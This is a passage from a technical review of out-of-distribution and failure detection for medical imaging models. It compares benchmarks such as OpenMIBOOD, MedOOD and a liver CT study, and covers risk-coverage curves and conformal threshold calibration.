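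The winning method is an ensemble of layers within one network. It computes a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum. Logistic regression fits the weights on validation images that include OOD examples, which Gutbrod and colleagues drew from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images. The other methods could use the validation images only to choose a setting or two. This gave the ensemble a large advantage that a clinic could not reproduce, because a clinic has no scans from hospitals and diseases it has not yet encountered. Gutbrod and colleagues mark the ensemble's results as potentially misleading.

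In their supplement, Gutbrod and colleagues show what the ensemble responds to by reporting results separately for each group of MIDOG images. The familiar images come from one tumour type and one scanner.

| Group | Scanner | Tumour type | Ensemble | ViM | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | New | Same | 98.56% | 58.97% | 51.71% |
| 1c | New | Same | 99.82% | 60.48% | 55.02% |
| 5 | Same | New | 71.50% | 61.97% | 60.16% |
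| 7 | Same | New | 73.78% | 50.65% | 53.71% |
| 6a | New | New, from another species | 98.95% | 61.78% | 54.09% |

Two of the seven near-OOD groups in MIDOG, groups 5 and 7, have the same institution, scanner and staining as the familiar images and differ only in the tumour. The other five come from new sources, and the ensemble separates them from the familiar images almost perfectly. Its average AUROC is 91.84% across all seven groups but only 72.6% on groups 5 and 7. The ensemble uses early layers, where a change of scanner shows up as different colours and edges, so it mostly detects changes in source.

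Even these two groups do not isolate semantic shift. Gutbrod and colleagues count a new tumour type as a semantic shift, but "dividing cell" is still a correct label for a dividing cell in another tumour. In the other two tasks, the new instruments and diseases come from separate collections, so the source changes along with the class. None of the three tasks provides a new class from an unchanged source, as removing an organ from OrganAMNIST does.

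OASIS-3 does include a clean test of a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues withheld all the scans from one of eight MRI scanners, a Siemens Vision, and used them as covariate-shifted images. The ensemble separated these perfectly from the familiar scans, and ViM had an AUROC of 97.63%, but softmax probability had 54.54%. Gutbrod and colleagues corrected the orientation of the Siemens scans, which differed from the rest, but any trace left by the correction would have made the scanner easier to recognise.

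### Confident mistakes and surgical smoke

The surgical task also shows why softmax probability does so badly. The classifier's mean confidence in "grasper" rose from 79.07% on familiar frames to 94.04% on frames from pig surgery. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the features of the pig-surgery frames lay mostly near those of graspers, and they suspect the classifier uses "grasper" for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

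Softmax probability had an AUROC of 34.61% on the pig surgery frames, so a rule that flags low confidence would have flagged familiar frames more readily than these. The energy score did worse, at 14.38%. The layer ensemble reached 99.87% and the Residual score 95.46%, because neither relies on the classifier's confidence. The pig surgery frames lie near the grasper class, but they evidently also differ from it in ways the logits don't capture.

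Some apparent failures are more excusable because the OOD dataset overlaps with a known class, much as the coronal organ crops do. Gutbrod and colleagues used images of bowel polyps as far-OOD data, and the classifier predicted "no instrument" more confidently on them than on familiar frames. Softmax probability had an AUROC of only 28.45%. But only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is correct for 99% of them.

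To study a milder change, Gutbrod and colleagues sorted frames from the gallbladder operations by the amount of smoke, which surgeons produce when they seal tissue with heat. The instrument is still clearly recognisable in medium smoke but not in heavy smoke. Detecting heavy smoke would matter more to a clinic, and the ensemble did this better, with an AUROC of 84.43% compared with 45.67% for medium smoke. Softmax probability reached 40.30% for heavy smoke and 23.77% for medium smoke.

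Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the result for medium smoke to the classifier's training task. The smoke often drifts through parts of the image without instruments, and a network trained to recognise instruments makes little use of those parts. The same smoke might have affected the features much more if the task had been to recognise organs.

That could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one far below it. The way the videos were divided is a likely cause. The clear test frames, which count as familiar, all come from one operation that the classifier did not train on. The smoky test frames come from that operation and four others, and the classifier trained on clear frames from those four. A smoky frame from one of those four may score as more familiar than a clear test frame because the classifier trained on the same patient, lighting and camera.

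### Brain scans from other hospitals, children and Africa

Lotfi and colleagues built a second benchmark, MedOOD, to test their normalizing flow on changes that a hospital might meet. The familiar images are MRI scans of adults with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the classifier separates the most aggressive form from lower-grade ones. The flow had an overall AUROC of 84.61%, against 80.65% for ViM and 46.57% for softmax probability. Its results on some of the OOD sets were:

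| OOD scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MRI of the abdomen or lower spine | 100% |
| Simulated motion, ghosting or noise | 100% |
| Head CT | 99.06% |
| Children with brain tumours | 80.53% |
| Healthy adults | 62.69% |
| Simulated low resolution | 61.56% |
| Adults with brain tumours, sub-Saharan Africa | 60.14% |
| Patients with stroke | 58.96% |

The detector flags every scan of the wrong organ, an error any radiographer would notice, but it is little better than chance at flagging scans from African patients. Lotfi and colleagues say the African scans differ in quality and in how the disease presents, and they acknowledge subtle population shifts as a weakness. If the classifier worked poorly on patients at a hospital in the region, this detector would give little warning, and the AUROC doesn't measure how well the classifier works on them.

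The low figure may be partly due to the makeup of the familiar test set. Of its 155 scans, 80 come from a hospital in Bern that supplied no training scans. Lotfi and colleagues count these as familiar because they show the same organ and disease with the same type of MRI. The 60 African scans could count as familiar for the same reason, but the benchmark classes them as OOD.

Suppose a detector scored every scan from Bern and Africa above every scan from the training collection, but could not tell Bern from Africa. An African scan would then outscore all 75 scans from the training collection and, on average, half of the 80 from Bern. The AUROC would be (75 + 40)/155, or 74%. The remaining 26 points depend on telling one new hospital from another. The flow's AUROC was 60.14%, so if it also scored Bern and Africa alike, some African scans must have scored no higher than scans from the training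 collection.

The weak result for low resolution has a simpler possible cause. Lotfi and colleagues shrank every scan from 240 × 240 × 155 points to 112 × 112 × 112 before giving it to the network. This discards much of the detail that the simulated artefact was meant to remove, so the detector cannot use the loss of that detail to identify low-resolution scans.

The stroke scans in MedOOD come from ATLAS, a public collection that Gutbrod and colleagues also used. In their benchmark, ViM separated the stroke scans from the familiar brain scans with an AUROC of 98.19%. In MedOOD, the flow reached only 58.96%, although it did better than ViM on diagnostic shifts. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different networks, tasks and selections of scans. But Gutbrod and colleagues' familiar scans come from a single research project, whereas Lotfi and colleagues' come from many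 centres. When the familiar scans already vary in source, a new source stands out less, and the detector has to detect the stroke itself.

Hong and colleagues recommend that training scans vary in view, quality, protocol and patient group, because variety makes the classifier more robust. The comparison suggests that this variety may also lower a detector's AUROC, even when the detector is no worse at recognising disease.

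### CT settings and survival predictions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a change of scanner makes a model worse, which the MRI benchmarks do not measure, and how well the change can be detected. They used planning CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer. Their networks predict how a patient's risk of four outcomes develops over time: death, and the cancer's return at the original site, in nearby lymph nodes or elsewhere in the body.

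Researchers trained 16 models, one for each combination of four CT settings and four outcomes. They trained each model on scans with the more common values of a setting, then tested it on 100 patients with those values and 100 with less common ones. For slice thickness, the familiar scans had 2 mm slices and the unfamiliar ones 2.5 mm. All 16 models made worse predictions on the unfamiliar scans, though by very different amounts.

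The usual OOD scores failed to reliably detect the unfamiliar scans. Across the four outcomes, the average AUROC of the nine existing scores ranged from 41% to 55%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the values below 50% to a difference in what the logits mean. Most patients survive the early intervals, so training pushes the logits for familiar scans towards large negative numbers. Unfamiliar scans produce logits closer to zero, and because these are larger, a score such as energy rates the scans as more familiar.

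All nine scores are computed from the model's outputs. Zhao and colleagues did not test Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or other distance scores, the kind that detected new scanners in OpenMIBOOD. Their results therefore show that output scores transfer badly to survival models, but not that CT settings are hard to detect. A hospital could also read all four settings from the scan's file, as they did to build the benchmark.

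The proposed HazardDev score adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average in each time interval. Its average AUROC was between 56% and 59%. Because the training average is the same for everyone, the score ranks patients by their total predicted risk. A clinic that used it would send the patients with the highest predicted risk for review, regardless of which scanner they had been in.

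The most useful result compares harm with detectability. The C-index in the next table is the chance that the model correctly predicts which of two patients has the event first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Outcome and setting | C-index, familiar | C-index, unfamiliar | AUROC of HazardDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread elsewhere, exposure time | 0.891 | 0.593 | 64.6% |
| Death, exposure time | 0.725 | 0.686 | 62.4% |
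| Return in lymph nodes, slice thickness | 0.741 | 0.577 | 52.3% |
| Death, slice thickness | 0.658 | 0.657 | 54.2% |

The first two shifts are about equally detectable, but the first ruins the predictions and the second barely affects them. The third seriously damages the predictions and is almost undetectable. Over all 16 cases, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and HazardDev's AUROC was 0.258, and the rank correlation was 0.050.

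These C-indices are very uncertain. Cancer returned in the lymph nodes of only 134 of the 2,366 patients, so a test group of 100 would contain about six such cases. Some of the larger drops may be mostly due to chance, which weakens any correlation. The benchmark gives no reason to think that detectable changes are harmful, but it cannot rule out a moderate link between detectability and harm.

### Visible changes that detectors overlook

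A change that is obvious to a person can also be very hard for a detector to pick up. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* tested 40 detection methods, mainly on photographs of skin lesions. The classifier was trained on pictures without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and the detectors had to flag pictures that contained ink or a chart.

Most methods detected marks better when their colour was similar to that of the lesions. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 77.0% for red ink and 63.6% for green, purple and black ink. One would expect the reverse, since black ink looks less like skin than red ink does. Across the ink and chart tests, methods that use the network's internal features scored an average of 7.1 points lower on dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 points lower for methods that use the network's output.

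To check that colour itself was responsible, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, and the difference remained. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart is bright, and added small squares as artefacts. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the networks, dark squares became easier to detect.

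Their explanation is that Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to features that vary widely among the training images, and ink colour mostly affected those features. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions raised the AUROC for dissimilar ink from 63.6% to 75.8% and barely changed it for red ink. Finding those directions required examples of artefacts sorted by colour, though the examples used were charts rather than ink.

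The marks that the detector missed reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points on pictures with purple ink and by 9 points on pictures with black ink. With surgical smoke, the detector also missed a change outside the region that the classifier relies on. In both cases the detector depends on features that the classifier learned for another purpose. OrganAMNIST crops contain little besides the organ, so a detector tested on them has few chances to miss such changes.

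### Whether to flag a harmless change of scanner

Researchers disagree over whether to flag covariate shift at all, and even a perfect detector would not settle the question. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues for tolerating it, because a classifier is supposed to generalise beyond its training data and a benchmark that rewards flagging every covariate shift contradicts that purpose. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adopts this view and counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution. For example, a system should still recognise a dog in a blurry picture.

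Gutbrod and colleagues accept that this approach has value but want to measure detection and generalisation separately. Because medical training data is scarce, developers may be unable to make a classifier robust to every scanner, and detecting a new scanner may then be more achievable.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose detector A responds mainly to the source of a scan and detector B only to its content. Both receive equal numbers of familiar scans and scans of known organs from a new scanner, plus some scans of an unknown organ from the old scanner.

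| Kind of scan | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Known organ, new scanner | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unknown organ, old scanner | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the test is to distinguish the new scanner's images from familiar scans, detector A has an AUROC of 100% and detector B has 50%. In a full-spectrum test, the new scanner's images count as familiar, and the detector has to pick out the unknown organ. B then has an AUROC of 100%, while A has 50% because it ranks the unknown organ above the familiar scans but below those from the new scanner.

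The Mahalanobis ensemble behaves much like detector A on MIDOG, where it detected new scanners far more easily than new tumours. It would probably do poorly in a full-spectrum version of the same benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues report the results separately, which at least lets readers see which kind of detector they have, as a single pooled AUROC would not.

When scans come from a new hospital, no one knows in advance whether the change will harm a model's performance. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained on NIH images had an AUROC for pneumonia of 75.0% on NIH images, 69.5% at Mount Sinai and 72.5% in Indiana. The drop was statistically significant at Mount Sinai but not in Indiana. Yet a network could recognise images from either place almost without error, so a good detector of unfamiliar sources would have flagged nearly all the images from both.

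That makes the full-spectrum position hard to defend on a hospital's first day with a new scanner, when nobody has checked the classifier's predictions. The position is much more reasonable once the hospital has tested the classifier on labelled scans from that machine, because further flags would then add nothing to what the staff know. In the meantime, Hong and colleagues also see the flags as a way to collect shifted scans for further training.

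An image-based detector adds most when a scan differs in a way that the file's metadata does not record. The metadata already shows when a scan comes from a new device or site. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* makes this distinction explicitly and concentrates on artefacts such as ink because they leave no trace in the metadata.

Another option is to score the two kinds of change separately. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) finds little or no consensus in the field about covariate shift and proposes a normalizing flow designed only to detect it. The flow focuses on fine image detail, where differences in noise and sharpness appear. A hospital could send alarms from such a detector to the staff who maintain the scanners, and reserve the radiologist's time for scans that may show something the classifier has never learned.

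## Whether flagged scans are the ones the model gets wrong

As the ten-scan example showed, the unfamiliar scans are not always the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misreads 5% of 900 familiar scans and 30% of 100 unfamiliar ones.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar | 70 | 30 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 100 unfamiliar scans in the bottom row. The model is right about 70 of these, and 45 of its 75 mistakes go unflagged because they are on familiar scans. A perfect failure detector flags the 75 mistakes in the right-hand column. The two detectors have only 30 flagged scans in common, even though the model's error rate is six times higher on unfamiliar scans.

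In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) make the same point about segmentation models, which outline organs or tumours.

### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve measures failure detection directly. Coverage is the share of scans that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted scans. With s as the OOD score and τ as the threshold:

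coverage(τ) = (scans with s ≤ τ) / (all scans)

risk(τ) = (errors among scans with s ≤ τ) / (scans with s ≤ τ)

In the earlier example of ten scans, numbered from most to least familiar, the classifier was wrong about scans 4, 7, 9 and 10. Accepting the first five scans gives a coverage of 50% and a risk of one in five, or 20%. The next table compares the familiarity score with two ideal scores. One ideal score, the perfect source detector, ranks every scan from the training hospital below every scan from elsewhere but orders the scans within each group at random, so its risks are averages.

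| Coverage | Score in the example | Perfect source detector | Perfect failure detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 80% | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average over all ten levels | 18.9% | 27.1% | 11.3% |

The bottom row shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The source detector has an AUROC of 100% for detecting unfamiliar scans, compared with 88% for the score in the example, but it leaves more errors among the accepted scans.

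Zenk and colleagues recommend the AURC partly because it also reflects the model's accuracy. A model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower curve, even if its confidence scores are no better at ranking them. Because a segmentation can be partly right, they set each scan's risk to one minus its Dice score.

Ahmed, Dera and colleagues (2022) measured some points on such a curve for OrganAMNIST in *Failure Detection in Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging*. They trained a Bayesian version of ResNet-18, which treats each weight as a normal distribution and carries the mean and variance through every layer. Each prediction has its own variance, and the system withholds its answer when that variance exceeds a threshold. They tested three thresholds on clean images and on images with added noise.

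| Threshold | Withheld, clean | Error rate of the rest | Withheld, heavy noise | Error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.8% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Loosest | 22.0% | 1.9% | 58.6% | 39.5% |
| Middle | 32.0% | 0.8% | 75.8% | 30.7% |
| Strictest | 46.0% | 0.3% | 89.8% | 20.3% |

On clean images, the strictest threshold removes nearly all the errors, but it withholds about 8,200 of the 17,778 test images, and the classifier had classified about 79% of those correctly. Under heavy noise, the same threshold withholds nine images in ten, and 20% of the images it lets through are still misclassified. A threshold that keeps errors rare on familiar scans therefore may not do so on unfamiliar ones.

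Ahmed and colleagues chose the thresholds based on how the variance changed on the test images as noise increased, which probably makes the results look better than they should. They report abstention results only for the Bayesian network, so it is unclear whether a plain softmax threshold would have done as well.

### Unfamiliar 3D scans that the model handles well

In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested six existing detectors on two tasks: outlining lung nodules in chest CT and a benign tumour of the hearing nerve in brain MRI. They built 13 tests from new scanners, other patient groups, other body regions and simulated artefacts. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar scans that a detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so random guessing scores 0.95.

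The best general-purpose method had a mean FPR95 of 0.59. The best method designed for segmentation, Karimi and Gholipour's detector, had a mean of 0.31. Vasiliuk and colleagues beat both, with a mean of 0.25, using a method that has no neural network. It counts how many points in a scan have each brightness, compresses the counts into a shorter vector, and measures the distance to the closest training scan.

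They also measured how well the segmentation model worked on each set of scans, so we can compare how much a change harms segmentation with how often the brightness detector misses that change.

| Unfamiliar scans | Dice, familiar | Dice, unfamiliar | Missed by the brightness detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, new scanner | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0% |
| MRI, simulated motion | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0% |
| MRI, healthy brains | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0% |
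| CT, simulated distortion | 0.50 | 0.13 | 15% |
| CT, new scanner | 0.50 | 0.18 | 88% |

The detector flags essentially all the MRI scans with simulated motion, which barely affects the model, and misses most of the CT scans from new scanners, where the model does badly. (Different labelling in the second CT collection may explain part of that drop.)

The healthy brains contain no tumour, so the correct outline is empty. The mean Dice of 0.85 therefore suggests that the model correctly outlined nothing in about 85% of the 359 scans, or roughly 305. Flagging all 359 is a perfect result by the usual measure, but Vasiliuk and colleagues argue that rejecting a correct output should count as a mistake.

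A follow-up the same year, *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023), proposed a measure called Expected Performance Drop. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar scans, then averages how far Dice falls below the familiar average across all the unfamiliar scans, counting each flagged scan as no loss. Suppose the familiar average is 0.90 and four unfamiliar scans have Dice scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. Accepting all four gives a drop of (0 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.70)/4 = 0.30. Flagging the last two reduces it to 0.10/4 = 0.025.

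The detectors ranked differently on this measure than on AUROC. On MRI, softmax entropy had the lowest mean AUROC of the seven methods, 47%, but the best performance drop, −0.01. It accepted most of the unfamiliar scans, and the model segmented those well. G-ODIN had an AUROC of 89% but a drop of 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 from flagging nothing, because it alters the segmentation model itself. Flagging helped more on CT, where the best detector reduced the drop from 0.38 to 0.15 with an AUROC of only 68%. However, the measure barely penalizes a detector for flagging scans that the model segments well.

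### Disagreement between networks

Later work on segmentation found a better signal in how much the outlines from separately trained networks differ. A common way to train a segmentation model is to divide the training scans into five parts and train five networks, each leaving out a different part. The final outline averages their outputs, and it is probably unreliable if the five separate outlines differ a lot.

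Gottlich, Korfiatis and colleagues (2023), in *AI in the Loop*, tested this on kidney tumours. They computed the Dice score between the segmentations from each of ten pairs of networks and flagged a CT scan if the median was below 0.90, roughly the agreement between human readers. The method flagged 122 of 300 scans from an outside collection. Mean Dice was 0.37 for the flagged scans, 0.89 for the rest and 0.67 for all 300. The gain was large, but someone would have to review 41% of the scans.

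Zenk and colleagues compared the mean of these pairwise scores with other methods on six collections of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans. Pairwise Dice had the best AURC overall. The Mahalanobis detector ranked first on most of the collections at recognising unfamiliar scans but was not among the best at finding poor outlines, which is the most direct evidence that a method can be good at OOD detection but mediocre at detecting failures.

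Pairwise Dice can also miss failures when the networks make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, all five outlined the same wrong region, so the failure went undetected. The kidney collection had no deliberate change of scanner or patient group but still contained many failures, which a perfect OOD detector would have missed.

### A liver model in clinical use

Most of these tests use public research collections, but Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) used routine clinical scans from 73 sites in 8 countries. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, they studied a model already deployed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. They set thresholds on 400 patients, then tested those thresholds on 400 other patients from their internal database and 100 from an external one, whose scans came from 69 sites in 7 countries.

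Nobody had drawn correct outlines for these scans, so clinicians judged the model's outlines. An outline counted as a failure if at least 10% of the liver slices needed editing before clinical use. One radiologist labelled the scans used to set the thresholds. For the test scans, three readers scored each scan from 1 to 5, and a majority vote decided the label. There were 52 failures among the threshold scans, 13 in the internal test set and 5 in the external one. The most common failure was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe.

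The researchers compared six scores. Three use the model's averaged output: softmax probability, energy and temperature scaling. The other three, which they call training-based, use the separate outputs of the five networks: ensemble uncertainty at each point in the scan, pairwise Dice and a new pairwise surface Dice. In the table, false alarms are good outlines that the method flagged.

| Method | Failures caught, internal | False alarms | AUROC | Failures caught, external | False alarms | AUROC |
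|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 64% | 2 of 5 | 48% | 60% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 55% | 0 of 5 | 40% | 37% |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 56% | 1 of 5 | 17% | 47% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 37% | 78% | 5 of 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Pairwise Dice | 11 of 13 | 23% | 91% | 5 of 5 | 24% | 100% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 of 13 | 12% | 97% | 5 of 5 | 23% | 100% |

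The training-based scores probably did better because each network learned from a different selection of scans. When the training scans don't make clear where the outline should go, as with an unusually shaped liver, the networks are more likely to draw different outlines. Averaging their outputs can hide that disagreement. The five networks already run on every scan, so comparing their outlines takes little extra computation.

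Surface Dice is more sensitive than ordinary Dice to small local errors in a large organ like the liver. If one network outlines 1,500 ml of liver and another outlines the same region but leaves out 30 ml at the tip of a lobe, their Dice score is still 0.99, although a surgeon might need that part. Surface Dice is the share of the two outlines' surfaces that lie within 2 mm of each other, so a local error at the boundary lowers it more.

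Even the best method produced mostly false alarms. It flagged about 59 internal scans to catch 13 failures, and about 27 external scans to catch 5. The perfect catch rates are also much less certain than they look, because they rest on only 18 failures. Bennett and colleagues give a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but they calculated it by resampling the test scans, and resampling failures that were all caught can never produce a miss. The number of failures caught did not differ significantly between surface Dice and the other two training-based methods.

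A threshold from this study might not suit the next version of the model. The method flags a scan when the mean pairwise surface Dice falls below about 0.997. If retraining made the five networks agree more closely, including on their mistakes, failures could score above the threshold and go unflagged. If they agreed less, there would be more false alarms. Bennett and colleagues warn that resetting the threshold requires a new set of failures, which become harder to find as the model improves. At the internal test set's failure rate, a hospital would have to review about 1,600 scans to collect another 52 failures.

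### Whether the same methods do well at both tasks

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 uncertainty methods on several tasks, mostly with the same networks. The tasks included OOD detection and selective prediction, in which the model withholds its least certain answers. Selective prediction was scored by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

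They explain why the rankings can differ by deriving the ideal score for each task. For OOD detection, it is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which compares how common image x is among unfamiliar and familiar images. For selective prediction, it is the model's expected error on x. The ideal OOD score depends only on the images, so it would be the same for a model that classifies organs and one that grades tumours, even if one were nearly always wrong.

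Their main comparison uses a third quantity, regret, which is the model's expected error minus that of the best possible model. For example, if a sagittal crop leaves a 50% chance that a kidney is the left one, choosing either side has an expected error of 50% but no regret, because even the best model would be wrong half the time. Paplhám and colleagues estimated regret using images that many people had labelled. The table shows how closely the ranking of methods by regret matched the other two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

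| Images | Regret and selective prediction | Regret and OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 0.96 | 0.18 near-OOD, 0.04 far-OOD |
| DCIC (eight varied datasets), median | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| APPA-REAL (ages of faces) | 0.92 | 0.64 near-OOD, 0.47 far-OOD |

These figures limit how closely the OOD and selective-prediction rankings can match. If regret has a correlation of a with one ranking and b with the other, the correlation between the two rankings is at most ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]. For CIFAR-10H, the maximum is about 0.45 with near-OOD images and 0.32 with far-OOD images, so a method's place in an OOD ranking is a poor guide to its place in a selective-prediction ranking. For the face images, the maximum is 0.89, so the two rankings could be similar.

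The comparison probably overstates the problem for a clinic that receives scans of both familiar and unfamiliar organs. Paplhám and colleagues measured selective prediction only on familiar images. If the test also included organs the model had never learned, the model would get every one of them wrong, and a good OOD detector would gain an advantage.

### The case against using a classifier's own scores

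Li, Lu and colleagues, whose cat-and-dog example appeared earlier, go further in a 2025 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, extended as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones, whichever score a developer computes from it.

Distance scores can fail because the classifier never learned the features that matter. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, the features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Even when the network has learned useful features, the detector cannot identify which ones to use. Selecting the best features for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

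Uncertainty scores fail in a different way, by confusing ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so a model's uncertainty about which label to give is reasonable. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies:

- Ensembles measure uncertainty caused by limited training data. With unlimited familiar data that uncertainty would disappear, but unfamiliar images would still exist.
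- Training on examples of unfamiliar images helps mainly when later ones resemble them. In one experiment, it also reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.
- Larger models help slowly. With the largest one tested, a classifier that had seen both kinds of image still could not fully separate them using the model's features.

Modelling the familiar images directly does not solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values of a single measurement follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives the highest OOD scores to values farthest from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 85.5%. Scoring larger values as less familiar gives 92.1%, even though this rule describes the familiar data very poorly. However, choosing this rule requires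 knowing that unfamiliar values tend to be larger.

This argument is strong for new classes, but the claim that the limit is unavoidable is less certain. Li and colleagues estimate the limit with a classifier that draws a straight boundary through the network's final features. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate images that this classifier cannot. In OpenMIBOOD, features from earlier layers identified images from new scanners almost perfectly.

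The one direct response in the recent literature, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), is mostly supportive. It describes a benchmark that had wrongly placed a class from the training data in its OOD set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so a faulty test can account for part of what looks like a conceptual failure. But the paper also found a gap between ordinary detectors and ones trained with unfamiliar examples, as Li and colleagues did.

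The criticism is much weaker for failure detection, because uncertainty about the label is reasonable to measure when the aim is to find wrong labels.

### Why a correct answer may still deserve a flag

Guérin and colleagues would drop OOD detection as a goal and look for errors directly. The best argument for keeping it, already made for coronal slices, is that a correct prediction on an unvalidated kind of scan may be luck. Suppose an organ classifier labels any strange texture "liver", much as the surgical classifier in OpenMIBOOD seemed to label unfamiliar instruments "grasper". On images from a new scanner, it would label every liver correctly but also label every spleen "liver". A failure detector that accepted the livers would score well on them, but a clinician would have no reason to trust those predictions.

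The evidence on failure detectors also gives some reason for caution. Ahmed and colleagues' thresholds missed far more errors on noisy images than on clean ones, and Zenk and colleagues found networks that made the same mistake. In both cases, the system accepted wrong answers because its confidence was misleading. A separate measure of how unusual the scan is might have caught some of them.

OOD detectors are also easier to set up where failures are rare. A developer can set a false alarm rate using familiar scans alone, whereas Bennett and colleagues first needed a radiologist to find 52 bad outlines. But these detectors flag many scans that the model handles well, such as the healthy brains in Vasiliuk and colleagues' study. Once someone has measured the model's accuracy on such scans, a failure detector better identifies which individual answers need checking.

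## Thresholds, false alarms and the number of test scans needed

A clinic has to choose its threshold before it knows which unfamiliar scans will arrive, but it can base that choice on the many familiar scans it already has.

### Setting a threshold from familiar scans

The usual method is to set aside some familiar scans that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and place the threshold so that few of their scores exceed it. Conformal calibration is a version of this with a mathematical guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert each score into a p-value. With higher scores meaning less familiar, the formula is:

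p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scans with s_i ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Here s(x) is the new scan's score, the s_i are the calibration scores and n is the number of calibration scans. The detector flags the scan if p(x) is at most α, the false alarm rate the clinic will accept.

Suppose n = 99 and α = 5%. The detector flags a new scan if its score is among the five highest of the 100 scores, including its own. A familiar scan is equally likely to rank at any of the 100 positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any OOD score, even a crude one, and for any distribution of the scores.

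The argument requires the new scan to be exchangeable with the calibration scans, meaning that any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) lists a second condition, that developers keep calibration data apart from the data used to fit the model. A detector tends to give its own training scans unusually low scores, so a threshold based on them would be too low and cause extra false alarms. This could be a problem for the normalizing flow of Lotfi and colleagues, which seems to have been trained on both the training and validation images of OrganAMNIST. That would leave only the test images for calibration.

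The guarantee does not cover the share of unfamiliar scans that the detector catches. A detector that gave every scan a random number would meet the 5% limit but catch only 5% of unfamiliar scans. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) likewise states that the conformal guarantee limits how often a system wrongly excludes familiar inputs, but not how often it wrongly accepts unfamiliar ones.

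The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that a clinic with an "unlucky" set can have too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. For continuous scores, the actual rate follows a known distribution, Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a 5% target, it gives these ranges:

| Calibration scans | Actual false alarm rate for 95% of calibration sets |
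|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this distribution on pictures of house numbers. They formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images and measured each set's actual false alarm rate on more than 520,000 other images. The 53 rates closely matched the theory.

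A clinic that wants a false alarm limit that holds more reliably than on average can raise the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for setting a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 99 calibration scans, a clinic that wants 95% confidence of staying below 5% must flag only scans that score above the second-highest calibration scan, instead of the fifth-highest. The higher threshold also catches fewer out-of-distribution scans.

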